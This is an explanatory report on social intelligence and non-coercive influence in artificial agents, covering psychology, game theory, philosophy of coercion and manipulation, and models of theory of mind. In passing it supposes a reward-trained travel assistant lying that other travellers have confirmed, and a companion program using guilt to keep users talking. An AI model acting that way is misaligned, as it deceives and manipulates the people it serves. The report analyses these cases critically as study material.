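# Social intelligence and non-coercive influence in artificial agents

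## Social intelligence and influence: the background

Social intelligence is the ability to understand others and act effectively among them. Psychologists have studied it in people for about a century. Computer scientists now study it in artificial agents, meaning software systems or robots that choose actions or messages in pursuit of a goal. Much of the interest is in what an agent can get others to do without force, using only words, signals and example.

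A small example shows most of the difficulty of influencing people without coercion. A railway cancels the last train from a country station, leaving three strangers on the platform: a nurse, a student and a salesman. A slow bus leaves in ten minutes. A taxi would get everyone home much sooner, but it needs half an hour to arrive, so anyone who waits for it misses the bus. The driver will take the job only for three fares. The railway's travel assistant, a program that can message all three, has the goal of getting them to share the taxi. It cannot offer vouchers or impose penalties.

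The assistant first has to find out why the student is hesitating. The student can afford the fare, the most obvious obstacle, but doubts that the salesman will stay. An agent that works this out exercises theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to predict behaviour. Persuading the student is a separate task. Telling the student that the salesman has confirmed might be enough, whereas an argument about value for money would achieve nothing. Then, once all three have agreed, a cousin rings the salesman and offers a lift. If the salesman accepts, the other two have neither taxi nor bus, so the assistant must also keep the group together until the car arrives.

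The abilities to understand people, influence them and hold a group together do not always occur together. One assistant might understand a student correctly but find nothing useful to write. Another might fill a shared taxi without understanding what any of the travellers is thinking. It might tell each of them that the others have confirmed, simply because that line worked on earlier evenings. How much influence depends on understanding other minds is therefore an empirical question.

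### Thorndike's definition and its two sides

The philosopher John Dewey used the term "social intelligence" as early as 1909, in *Moral Principles in Education*. He described it as "the power of observing and comprehending social situations" and paired it with "social power", a trained capacity for control. Dewey argued that schools should develop both and use them for social ends.

The idea took its lasting form eleven years later, when the psychologist Edward Thorndike (1920) argued in a magazine article, *Intelligence and Its Uses*, that a person has several intelligences rather than a single amount of one. For practical purposes he named three: mechanical intelligence for things, abstract intelligence for ideas and symbols, and social intelligence, "the ability to understand and manage men and women, boys and girls", which shows in acting wisely in human relations. The best mechanic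 in a factory may fail as a foreman for lack of social intelligence, while a successful politician would often have done well as a salesman, a hotel clerk or a confidence man. Thorndike's concept therefore includes skill used to swindle people as well as skill used in honest work.

Kihlstrom and Cantor (2000), in *Social Intelligence*, credit Thorndike with coining the term "social intelligence". A later handbook chapter, also called *Social Intelligence* (2019), credits him only with popularizing it, which fits better with Dewey's earlier use.

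Later psychologists tended to keep only one of the two verbs in Thorndike's definition, "understand" and "manage". In *Social Intelligence* (2005), a review of how psychologists have tried to measure the ability, Weis and Süß sort later definitions by whether they cover a cognitive side, understanding other people, or a behavioural side, acting wisely among them. Moss and Hunt's 1927 definition, getting along with others, is behavioural, while Wedeck's of 1947, judging feelings, moods and motivation correctly, is cognitive. Weis and Süß found only one later definition, Vernon's of 1933, that specified both sides as Thorndike's had. In 1987, Cantor and Kihlstrom redefined social intelligence as a person's fund of knowledge about the social world. Testing did little to settle the matter. The psychologist Frank Landy, in *History, Her Story*, called the research from 1920 to the early 1960s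 a "largely mindless empirical search" for anything that correlated with one ill-conceived test of 1926. Competing methods of scoring social intelligence are still in use.

Research on artificial intelligence adopted this split. In *Social Intelligence Data Infrastructure*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) sort datasets for natural language processing into a cognitive category, covering others' intents, beliefs and emotions, and a behavioural category, covering sharing information, influencing people and maintaining relationships. They add a situational category for awareness of the occasion, norms, culture and who is speaking. In the station example, situational intelligence would include knowing that strangers at midnight may not want their home addresses shared.

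*PERSO* (Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues, 2026), a test of language software on real online arguments, defines the behavioural side of social intelligence as choosing and carrying out social actions based on inferences about other people's mental states. Under that definition, the assistant that fills taxis with one stock line shows no behavioural intelligence, no matter how well the line works. Li and colleagues define the behavioural side by success in reaching social goals, so the stock line counts. They do think that a grasp of mental states includes prerequisites for effective communication, but this is a testable claim and not part of their definition. Their definition is better for studying whether influence requires understanding, because the *PERSO* definition already includes understanding as a requirement.

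*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda, uses "social intelligence" to mean a group's ability to cooperate effectively on the problems it faces. A group could lack this ability even if each of its members were perceptive and persuasive.

### Agents, policies and learning from reward

An artificial agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. A programmer can write a policy by hand, such as "if a traveller has not replied within two minutes, send a reminder." When people reply in their own words, hand-written policies soon fail to cover what they might say, and most of the agents relevant to this report learn their policies instead.

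In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a numerical reward that the designer defines, say 1 if all three travellers leave in the taxi and 0 otherwise. The agent tries actions and shifts its policy towards those that brought more reward. Nobody gives it the right message to copy. The reward may come only after the assistant has sent a dozen messages, and the learning method has to determine from that one number which of them helped. The agent also has to try unfamiliar messages on some evenings to discover whether they work better, at the risk that they work worse. Researchers call this the trade-off between exploration and exploitation.

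An agent rewarded for filling taxis gets the same reward whether its messages are true or false, unless the designer penalises falsehood. It could fill a taxi by falsely telling the student that the others have confirmed. The reward also does not require theory of mind. The agent may learn to model the student's doubts if that fills more taxis, but it may learn only a stock phrase if that works equally well.

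A language model learns to produce text by training on large amounts of it. Developers often train it further with reinforcement learning, such as by rewarding replies that people rate highly. It becomes an agent when someone gives it a goal, a role and a channel through which its text reaches others. The set-up can be very simple. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), the researchers gave OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 the conversation so far and written instructions to play a "Persuader Agent", which included the topic and the participant's name. The model then wrote the persuader's next turn. The agent's policy was how the trained model responded to those instructions.

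### Games, payoffs and beliefs

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each party's outcome depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Payoffs are numbers that represent how good each outcome is for each party. Suppose the nurse has already decided to wait for the taxi, so only the student and the salesman still have to choose. Each cell of the table lists the student's payoff first.

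| | Salesman waits for the taxi | Salesman takes the bus |
|---|---|---|
| **Student waits for the taxi** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Student takes the bus** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

Taking the bus is worth 2 to each traveller, whatever the other does. Waiting for the taxi is worth 3 to each if both wait, and nothing to someone who waits alone. This is a coordination game, because each traveller does best by matching the other's choice. It is stable for both to wait or for both to take the bus. Both travellers would prefer to wait together, but they can easily end up on the bus.

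The student's best choice depends on how likely the student thinks the salesman is to wait. If that probability is *p*, waiting is worth 3*p* on average and the bus is worth 2, so waiting is better only when *p* is above two thirds. If the nurse is undecided as well, the student needs both of the others to stay. If each stays independently with probability *p*, waiting is better only when 3*p*² > 2, so *p* has to exceed about 82%. Each extra stranger raises this threshold, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

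The same arithmetic shows how an agent without money or threats can still influence a choice. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019), a review of economic theory, distinguishes three broad ways to influence what people do. The first is to change their incentives, by payment or by threat of violence. The second is to make the desired action easier, as when drivers learn to open the car door with the far hand, which turns them to face any passing cyclist. The third is to provide information, and Kamenica calls only this persuasion. A voucher would raise the 3 in the table, and a fine for taking the bus would lower the 2. The fine would be coercion because it makes refusal worse. Truthfully reporting that the salesman has confirmed raises *p* and leaves the numbers in the table unchanged. The assistant could also make the taxi easier to take, with a button that books it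 in one tap.

Kamenica's targets know how the information was produced and update their beliefs rationally. Real travellers may also respond to the warmth of a message or to the fact that most people have gone one way. Such features are social cues, which affect people independently of any argument.

The student and the salesman both rank the shared taxi first and lack only confidence in each other. Many situations involve more conflict than that, and Dafoe and colleagues arrange games by how far the parties' interests agree. In games of pure common interest, whatever raises one party's payoff also raises the others', while in games of pure conflict, one party's gain always goes with another's loss. Mixed-motive games cover the broad range in between, where interests partly agree and partly clash. Suppose the taxi can go first to the student's village or to the salesman's. Each would rather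 get home first, but would prefer being second to having no taxi. They still have to settle on the same route, so this is both a coordination game and a mixed-motive game. An assistant that proposes a route therefore favours one of them, which gives the travellers some reason to ask whose side it is on.

Pure conflict is rare, which leaves wide room for influence without force. There are 144 distinct games with two players, two choices each and payoffs reduced to rankings, and Dafoe and colleagues point out that the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Adding a third player makes pure conflict rarer still, because at least two of the three will usually have something to gain by cooperating, if only against the third. Two of the travellers, for example, could agree to make the third pay most of the fare.

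### Measuring influence

A full taxi does not prove that the assistant influenced anyone, since the three might have shared it anyway. To measure influence, researchers need to know what would have happened without it, and the standard method is a randomised experiment. They randomly assign participants to a treatment group, which is exposed to the influence under study, or a control group, which isn't. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else. Without it, an assistant that mostly wrote to people who already wanted to share the taxi would seem more persuasive than it was.

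In an invented example, 1,000 travellers are stranded. Half get a message that lists the taxi and the bus. The other half get the same message plus a true statement that their fellow travellers have confirmed. If 50% of the first group and 62% of the second wait for the taxi, the effect is 12 percentage points. Relative to the control group, this is a 24% increase, which sounds larger but describes the same result. With 500 people in each group, chance alone leaves a margin of about 6 points either way, so the true effect is probably between 6 and 18 points. When researchers ask for opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, they report the difference between the two groups' averages, also in points.

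The effect a study measures depends on its control group. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, the control group talked only with the persuader agent, while in other conditions a second agent joined the conversation in the role of someone the persuader was also trying to convince. Comparing these conditions shows the effect of adding the second agent, but measuring how persuasive the first agent is would require a control group with no persuader.

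This kind of simple experiment also doesn't show how the influence worked. The result would be the same 12 points whether the assistant had modelled each traveller's doubts or sent everyone the same line. Testing whether understanding played a role requires a further comparison, for example between an agent that knows something about its target and an otherwise identical agent that does not. Thorndike raised a related difficulty in 1920. He doubted that pictures could safely stand in for reality in a test of social intelligence, such as one that shows a child photographs and asks which lady is worried, because social intelligence needs real people to respond to and time to adapt to them.

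The target of influence may be a person, another artificial agent or a group, and each needs a different measure. With a person, researchers record a choice, a stated opinion or a later action. People bring habits of thought, culture and expectations to the exchange, and researchers cannot erase a person's memory of one message before testing another.

This is often possible with an artificial agent, and the score can be very clear-cut. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) describes a scheme in which one agent starts with its own answer to a question and another argues for a different answer. Persuasion succeeds only if the first agent ends up with the answer the persuader argued for, so a switch to a third answer does not count. The persuasion rate is the probability of success over a set of such cases. It does not measure whether a change in the agent's output reflects a change of mind. Dafoe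 and colleagues also warn that machines may interact with each other very differently from how people do, with faster communication and signals that humans find hard to interpret, so a tactic that works on one kind of target may fail on the other.

Members of a group also influence one another. If the nurse reads the assistant's message and then persuades the student, one message has influenced two people, and counting them as separate successes would overstate the evidence. Researchers therefore often assign whole groups to treatment or control, so 300 travellers in groups of three give 100 independent observations. They also often record group outcomes, such as whether the members reach agreement, how long the agreement lasts, or whether they form a convention, which is a shared way of doing things that each member follows because the others do.

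## What separates persuasion from manipulation and coercion

Someone can fill a shared taxi by giving a true report, telling a lie, guilt-tripping people or threatening to cancel someone's ticket. Most people would accept the true report and object to at least some of the other methods. Explaining the difference is harder. Coercion is the best place to start because it has the longest literature.

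### Threats, offers and the baseline

Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* distinguishes two types of coercion. Physical coercion moves or confines a person's body. Volitional coercion usually works through threats, so that the person must act in a certain way to avoid harm. An agent that can only send messages can use only the volitional type. The modern debate about volitional coercion goes back to the philosopher Robert Nozick's 1969 article "Coercion", and most theorists who followed Nozick have held that threats coerce and offers do not.

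Threats and offers both attach consequences to what the other person does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion points out that "your money or your life" is robbery in an alley but might be a life-saving offer from a drug company. A proposal is a threat if the outcome the recipient likes less is worse than a baseline, meaning the normal or expected course of events, and an offer if it isn't. The robber is making a threat because people who keep their wallets normally walk home unharmed. A travel agent selling a holiday is making an offer, since people who don't pay for a holiday normally don't get one.

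*Coercive Offers* expresses a version of this in symbols, using a 1975 proposal by the philosopher Hillel Steiner. Let *a* be how well off the recipient is after complying, *b* how well off after refusing, and *n* how well off the recipient would have been with no proposal. An offer has *a* > *b* = *n*, and a threat has *n* > *a* > *b*. A "throffer", which rewards compliance and also punishes refusal, has *a* > *n* > *b*. Suppose the salesman at the station was going to take the bus, but tells the student, "I'll wait if you will." The student gets 3 by agreeing and 2 by refusing, and would have got 2 if the salesman had said nothing, so this is an offer. The requirement that *a* > *b* needs to be dropped for offers, because it excludes bad ones, such as offering someone a pound for their car, where accepting is worse than refusing.

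The harder problem is choosing the baseline *n*. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every morning, then proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, because nobody should be beating the slave. When these statistical and moral baselines differ, Nozick used whichever one the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten, so the moral baseline applies and the proposal is a threat.

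Nozick also considered a drug supplier who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 and now demands a disagreeable task as well. Here he takes the usual course of events as the baseline, and *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* objects that he shifts frameworks between the two cases. The recipient's preference explains the shift, since the addict would rather have the usual sale. Michael Gorr proposed letting the recipient's preference set the baseline in every case, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that customers would prefer free electricity, so by that standard a company that cuts off people who don't pay would be coercing them.

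Alan Wertheimer used a moral baseline throughout, so that a threat proposes to leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, and it coerces only if they have no reasonable choice but to give in. This account handles the cases of the slave and the electricity company. It has trouble with a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot", which looks coercive even though the officer is in the right. David Zimmerman's *Coercive Wage Offers* makes the related objection that coercion seems wrong because it undermines freedom, so a definition that already contains the wrongness gets the explanation backwards.

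Zimmerman also argued that some offers are coercive. If an employer on an island offers starvation wages and stops the workers from building boats, the offer should be compared with the life they could have had by leaving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the dispute over whether offers can coerce may be mostly verbal, because the coercion seems to lie in blocking the boats. That is probably right, so a single message may not show whether its sender is coercing anyone.

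### Two accounts of manipulation

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, which separates it from persuasion and coercion. A manipulator interferes with someone's decision without the person's awareness, typically by exploiting a weakness in how people decide, such as giving too much weight to whatever comes easily to mind. Someone who gives in to a threat, by contrast, usually knows what is going on. In the paper's example, the manager of a car dealership wants the sales team to work late. She can argue that summer shoppers stay out longer and will bring in more commission, offer overtime pay, or threaten to fire people. In each case the staff understand what she is doing and take it into account. Manipulation doesn't require a falsehood. In the middle of an argument, someone might casually mention an unrelated thing that their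 partner still feels guilty about, to wear the partner down.

Susser and colleagues' account of manipulation partly explains how far influence depends on understanding other minds. They argue that a manipulator must know something about a person's weaknesses to exploit them, and that closer targeting should make the attempt more effective. But they require only that the influence be intentionally hidden, so a crude trick that works the same way on everyone can still count as manipulation.

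The main rival is Robert Noggle's 1996 account, which treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls it the most influential account but rejects it. Noggle pictures beliefs, desires and emotions as levers with ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, desires should aim at things the person has reason to want, and emotions should fit the situation. A manipulator tries to move a lever away from the setting the manipulator thinks is ideal.

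The two accounts differ on two cases involving a person who loves martinis but ought not to drink. In the first, friends openly parade martinis in front of this person. Noggle's account counts this as manipulation because the friends create a desire for something the person has reason to avoid. Susser and colleagues say it isn't, because the person can see the temptation and decide what to do about it. In the second, the friends secretly plan to keep the person sober, and post true articles about alcohol and weight gain where the person will see them. Susser and colleagues call this manipulation. On Noggle's account it seems not to be, since the friends are moving the person's beliefs and desires closer to the ideal.

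The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) raises a serious problem for the view that manipulation is hidden influence. Nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are hard to miss, yet people commonly call them manipulative. Susser and colleagues reply that someone who recognises a guilt trip either cannot resist it, which makes it coercion, or gives in for bad reasons. This reply is not very convincing. Someone who gives in to a sulking friend has hardly been coerced, and "bad reasons" leaves out that the friend supplied them on purpose. Hiding an influence and corrupting someone's judgement are probably two separate faults that often occur together.

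*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) applies these ideas to text from AI systems. It uses "persuasion" to cover two kinds of output that are likely to change or reinforce what people do, believe or prefer. Rationally persuasive output relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making.

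Their definition of manipulative output, unlike that of Susser and colleagues, does not mention intention. This makes it easier to apply to language models, whose intentions, if they have any, are hard to establish. The definition also concerns how the influence works, not whether the outcome is good. In one of their examples, someone hears good reasons to give a child a nutritious meal, and the child turns out to be allergic to an ingredient. The persuasion was rational even though it led to harm.

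### Three questions to ask about any influence

Three questions drawn from these accounts sort most cases:

- Does the influence change the target's options, payoffs or beliefs?
- Does it work through the target's judgement, by giving the target something relevant to weigh?
- Would it survive disclosure, meaning that the target would respond in the same way after learning what the influencer was doing and why?

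Disclosure needs to cover only the purposes and facts that would surprise the target. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has asked whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarettes must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues answer that people can roughly guess the purpose and the method, and that this is enough. But if the alcohol industry had paid officials for the warnings to get smokers to take up drinking instead, the public would rightly feel manipulated.

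| Influence | What changes? | Through judgement? | Survives disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant evidence | Beliefs | Yes | Yes |
| Offer of payment | Payoffs: complying gets better | Yes | Yes |
| Credible threat | Payoffs: refusing gets worse | Yes | Yes |
| Lie | Beliefs | Yes, but from a false premise | No |
| Guilt trip | Feelings, and so the cost of refusing | Partly | Often |

No single question separates persuasion from both manipulation and coercion. A credible threat passes the questions about judgement and disclosure, so only the question about changed payoffs identifies it as coercion. Guilt trips often work even when the target knows about them, so anyone who wants to count them as manipulation has to rely on the question about judgement.

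### Hard cases

Whether a conditional proposal is a threat or an offer can depend on the baseline used to judge it. For example, two warehouses use software agents to share trucks. On a busy day, a warehouse gains 3 by borrowing a truck and loses 1 by lending one. The first warehouse's agent has always lent on request, while the second warehouse has never lent anything, so the second has been getting 3. The first agent now announces that it will lend only to those who lend in return. The second warehouse can get 2 by agreeing or 0 by refusing. Compared with the 3 it has been getting, the announcement is a threat, because either choice leaves it worse off. If neither warehouse owes the other anything, the baseline is 0 and the same announcement is an offer.

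The second reading seems better here. *Coercion* (2026), a teaching handout, reports a supporting example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which a merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than before but is only making them a poorer offer. But if a contract obliged the first warehouse to lend, the announcement would be a threat. The three questions cannot determine whether it is one, because that depends on what the parties owe each other.

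Walking out of a negotiation raises the same issue. A buyer's agent that leaves because the price is too high returns the seller to where they started, and nobody owed them a sale. A taxi driver who stops halfway across a moor and demands double the agreed fare is also threatening to walk away, but the passengers are entitled to the rest of the journey. If the walk-out is a bluff, it is also deceptive, and disclosing the bluff would make it fail. Cases are unclear when one side badly needs the deal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joan McGregor holds that exploiting greatly superior bargaining power over a dependent party can itself be coercion, whatever the baseline.

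A default setting does not change the options, and if it is easy to undo, it does not change the payoffs either. Suppose a booking page has "share a taxi" ticked in advance. Some travellers leave it ticked because they take it for a recommendation, which is a kind of judgement, and others because they never notice it. Once travellers are told about the default, it may still influence the first group but not the second, so the answers to the questions depend on the traveller.

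Defenders of defaults point out that a designer has to choose one setting or another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation replies that passengers on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle a job applicant to bump a rival out of the door just before it closes. Likewise, the fact that some influence is unavoidable doesn't excuse every deliberate use of it. A default that takes twenty minutes and three forms to undo also changes the payoffs, which makes it easier to criticise.

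A large number of true statements sent at once is harder to classify. An agent might send forty in a minute, all favouring one side, to someone who has to decide immediately. Any one of them could pass as rational persuasion. Together they may leave the person no time to judge which ones matter, and because the volume of claims can itself persuade, the person may be responding to the number rather than the content. If the agent disclosed that it was sending statements faster than the person could check them, most people would probably slow down. The classification depends on whether one assesses each statement or the whole message. It also depends on the target's expertise, since an expert might check all forty with ease, and on whether the target can put off the decision.

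A false claim that sounds sincere has a clear effect, but it may not count as manipulation. If an assistant tells the student that the salesman has confirmed when he hasn't, the student may reason well from a false premise, and the influence ends as soon as the student learns the truth. But a language model may make such a claim by mistake. Susser and colleagues would not call that manipulation, since nobody intended to hide anything. Under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, misrepresentation counts as manipulation if it is likely to degrade the student's decision. A pattern over many conversations can help distinguish honest errors from other false claims. Honest errors should sometimes hurt the assistant's chances of filling the taxi, so if nearly all the false claims help, chance is a poor explanation, even if nobody can say what the model intended.

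A companion program might say it is sad when the user leaves. When a friend says this, the friend's sadness is a relevant reason to stay, and El-Sayed and colleagues accept that emotional information belongs in rational deliberation. Whether the program's statement conveys such information depends on whether the program can be sad, which is an open question. The statement also makes leaving feel harder. If users learned that the developer kept the line because it lengthens conversations, many would presumably discount it, but some would still feel guilty. Susser and colleagues would not call this manipulation, because the influence is no longer hidden from those users. Under Noggle's account, it could still be manipulation if the developer thinks guilt is out of place.

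### How people classify everyday techniques

Philosophers' intuitions about such cases may not match other people's. In *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025) listed 42 influence techniques from 34 articles. They dropped two that confused people in a pilot study and asked 164 adults in the UK to rate the other 40. The participants imagined someone pressing them to do something they might be reluctant to do, such as hand over money, work for free or steal from an employer. They placed each technique on a scale from 1 (persuasion) through 4 (manipulation) to 7 (coercion). They also rated how harmful it was, how well it would work, how little choice it would leave them and how much it would hide the speaker's intentions.

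Presenting logical reasons was rated the most persuasive technique, with an average of 1.92, and threats the most coercive, with 6.60. A statistical analysis of the ratings for influence type, harm and covertness found two clusters rather than three. Eighteen techniques fell mainly into a persuasion cluster and 12 into a combined manipulation and coercion cluster. The other 10, including emotional pleas, promises of reward and appeals to social norms, had no clear majority in either.

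The clusters differed most in harm, which averaged 2.22 for persuasion and 4.89 for manipulation and coercion. They did not differ significantly in how much choice people thought they would have. Participants rated persuasion as more covert than manipulation and coercion (4.12 against 2.53), the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They rated being friendly and helpful as the most covert tactic (5.06) and threats as the least (1.71).

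This counts against using concealment as the only mark of manipulation. Participants rated guilt-tripping and persistence on the manipulative side, though they thought both fairly obvious. But the study is a weak test of the hidden-influence view. None of the 40 techniques is plain lying, which has to be covert to work, and participants who read a description of a technique already know it is being used. The scale also put manipulation halfway between persuasion and coercion, so participants could choose 4 to mean either "manipulation" or "somewhere in the middle".

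The ratings do help with the companion program. Eliciting guilt fell into the manipulation and coercion cluster in 130 of 160 ratings, while seeking sympathy fell into the persuasion cluster in 118 of 159. "I'm sad when you leave" could be an attempt to elicit guilt or to seek sympathy, and people may disagree about the program because they interpret the sentence differently.

### If the categories blur

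These categories may be of little use in practice. El-Sayed and colleagues themselves say that the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice". In their example, a fitness coach cites sound evidence for exercise but also shames the client about their body, so no single label fits the whole conversation. Muir and colleagues likewise take their 10 ambiguous techniques as evidence that influence lies on a continuum.

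Differences of degree can still matter a great deal. Kiener describes a threat to break someone's windows unless they kill another person. The threat is serious enough to be a wrongful interference, but nowhere near serious enough to excuse the killing. How much pressure counts as coercion depends on what the label is meant to justify. Similarly, a developer might tolerate a mildly one-sided message about taxis but reject the same slant in advice about surgery. The coach's evidence and shaming can also be judged separately, and the client would be better off if the coach stopped the shaming but kept giving the evidence.

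Researchers can sometimes measure how much a message's effect depends on concealment. In the invented station experiment, a message saying that the other travellers had confirmed raised the share who waited for the taxi by 12 percentage points. Researchers could add a third group that gets the same message with a plain account of why the assistant sent it. If the effect fell only to 11 points, concealment contributed little. A fall to 3 points would suggest that most of the effect depended on concealment, although the explanation might simply have annoyed some travellers.

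## How an agent can model another mind

The travel assistant at the station can see only what the student does and writes, such as a few steps towards the bus stop or a long pause before a reply. It has to infer the student's doubts and wishes from that behaviour, and the same behaviour usually fits several states of mind. Some researchers give an agent an explicit theory of how minds produce actions, while others train it to predict people's behaviour from examples. Nobody designed language models to do either, but some of them keep track of who believes what.

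### Working backwards from actions to goals

Inverse planning works out which goal would explain an agent's actions, the reverse of finding actions that achieve a goal. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed it as an account of how people understand each other. The method assumes that others act roughly rationally, meaning they tend to choose efficient ways of getting what they want.

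Suppose a walker is heading for either A or B, and an observer has no idea which, so each has a prior probability of 0.5. A walker going to A steps left with probability 0.8, and a walker going to B does so with probability 0.3. The walker steps left. Bayes' rule multiplies each goal's prior by the probability of the step under that goal, then rescales so that the results sum to 1:

P(A | left) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 0.73

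After a second left step, the likelihood of the two steps is 0.8² under A and 0.3² under the other goal, so belief in A rises to 0.64 / 0.73, or about 0.88. If the walker can only go left or right, a step to the right would then lower that belief to 0.67. The observer can also predict the third step by averaging over the two goals, weighted by its belief in each. The chance of another left step is 0.88 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.3, or about 74%.

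The figures 0.8 and 0.3 come from a model of planning. Baker and colleagues describe the walker's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the effects and penalties of those actions. Every step carries a penalty until the walker arrives, so short routes are best. The walker chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × value), where β measures how reliably the walker picks the best action. The observer learns more from each step if it assumes the walker is more rational. Doubling β in the example changes 0.8 and 0.3 to 0.941 and 0.155, and a single left step then raises belief in A to 0.86.

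In the first of three experiments, 16 people watched an "alien", a dot moving through a maze, and rated how likely it was to be heading for each of three marked goals. Some mazes had a wall with a gap in it. When the alien went around the wall, people thought it less likely to be heading for a goal that it could have reached sooner through the gap. A model that allowed the alien to change its goal occasionally matched people's ratings with a correlation of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation was 0.82 for a model with one fixed goal, because it had to treat every detour as noise.

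A crude rule, that the alien wants whatever it last moved towards, scored 0.96. It went wrong mainly when the latest steps fitted two goals equally well. People still favoured the goal that explained the earlier route, but the rule did not take that route into account. In the third experiment, people saw an alien's past routes and predicted its route from a new starting point. A model that allowed for stops along the way scored 0.96. An extended version of the crude rule scored only 0.54, as did the model with changing goals, which had been the best in the first experiment. Inverse planning therefore works well when the designer has supplied the right kinds of goal to choose from.

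### Adding beliefs

The 2009 models assume that the alien can see the whole maze, so its beliefs always match the facts. They cannot represent the student at the station, who hesitates because of a doubt about the salesman. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) removed this assumption.

In the main example, a hungry student leaves an office and sees a Korean food truck. The student walks past it and around a building, sees a Lebanese truck on the other side, and goes back to the Korean one. Most observers conclude that the student wanted Mexican food and thought a Mexican truck might be behind the building, although none appears in the scene. A student who liked Korean or Lebanese food best would have stopped at that truck on first seeing it.

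The model infers this by evaluating many combinations of desires and initial beliefs. For each combination, it calculates what the student could see from each point, how that would change the student's beliefs, and where a student with those beliefs and desires would probably walk next. It then assigns more probability to the combinations that make the student's actual route likely. The mathematical framework is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings and assigns a probability to each way the rest might be.

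The researchers compared the full model with three simpler ones on 73 scenarios, using the judgements of 16 people. The table shows the correlations.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Assumes the agent knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Ignores the cost of walking | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Uses only cues from the agent's motion | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Motion cues predicted people's judgements about beliefs almost exactly as well as the full model, without representing any beliefs. But the researchers had to fit ten weights to achieve this, and most of the predictions fell into two clusters. In a second experiment, 176 people watched someone search for food carts and inferred where the hidden carts were. The full model scored 0.91, while the motion cues scored 0.61 even with 48 weights. This result favours the full model. It also shows that modelling minds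 has a practical use, because an observer can learn about the world from what someone else has evidently seen.

### What I think you think

The salesman, unlike a food truck, might try to predict what the student will do. He decides whether to wait for the taxi based on whether he expects the student to wait, and that expectation depends on what he thinks the student expects him to do.

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) extends POMDPs to settings with more than one agent. An ordinary POMDP treats other agents as noise in the environment. In an interactive POMDP, the agent is uncertain about the physical world and also about which of several models describes the other agent, including what that agent believes. These models are nested in levels. A level-0 student has beliefs only about the physical world, such as whether the taxi will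 come. A level-1 student also has beliefs about what the salesman believes about the taxi, and a level-2 student has beliefs about what the salesman thinks the student believes.

The worked example is a game with two doors. Opening one wins a prize worth 10 points, and opening the other, which hides a tiger, loses 100. A player can open a door or give up 1 point to listen for a growl, which comes from the tiger's side 85% of the time. On the last move, opening a door is better than listening only if the player is more than 90% sure where the tiger is. One growl is not enough, but two from the same side raise the probability to 97%.

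In the two-player version, the game places the tiger again at random whenever anyone opens a door. If the other player opened one between the two growls, the first growl is out of date and the second alone locates the tiger with only 85% probability, so the first player should listen again. Creaks give some warning that a door has been opened but are not fully reliable. The first player therefore has to work out what the other has probably heard and whether it would be enough to make them open a door.

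Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that no agent can change another's beliefs directly, which they say rules out "mind control". An agent can influence those beliefs only by changing something the other can observe, as the travel assistant does when it sends a message.

Each extra level of nesting multiplies the computation required. If the agent considers *M* possible models at every level, a problem at level *l* requires solving roughly *M^l* ordinary POMDPs. With ten models, that is 10 at the first level, 100 at the second and 1,000 at the third. Even a single POMDP can be very hard to solve. With unlimited nesting, an agent can only approximate the solution.

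Level-k reasoning, an idea from behavioural game theory, limits how many levels deep an agent reasons about another agent's reasoning. A level-0 player follows some simple rule, such as choosing at random. A level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level 1, and so on up to a chosen level *k*. With only one model at each level, the agent solves one problem per level. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) uses the closely related cognitive hierarchy model to predict the other agent's intentions, in time that grows only linearly with the depth of reasoning.

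The saving makes the assumption about level 0, which doesn't reason about others at all, very important. In the taxi game from the start of the report, waiting is worth 3 if the other person also waits and nothing otherwise, and the bus is worth 2. If a level-0 salesman tosses a coin, waiting is worth 1.5 on average, so a level-1 student takes the bus. A level-2 student expects the salesman to reason the same way and also takes the bus, and so does everyone at higher levels. If the level-0 salesman instead waits 80% of the time, waiting is worth 2.4 and everyone at higher levels waits. Deeper reasoning doesn't change the choice in either case.

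### Learning to predict other agents

Inverse planning and nested beliefs both require a designer to specify what others might want and how they choose. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) presents ToMnet, a system designed to learn this by observing many artificial agents as they move around small grids. It learns to predict what a new agent will do.

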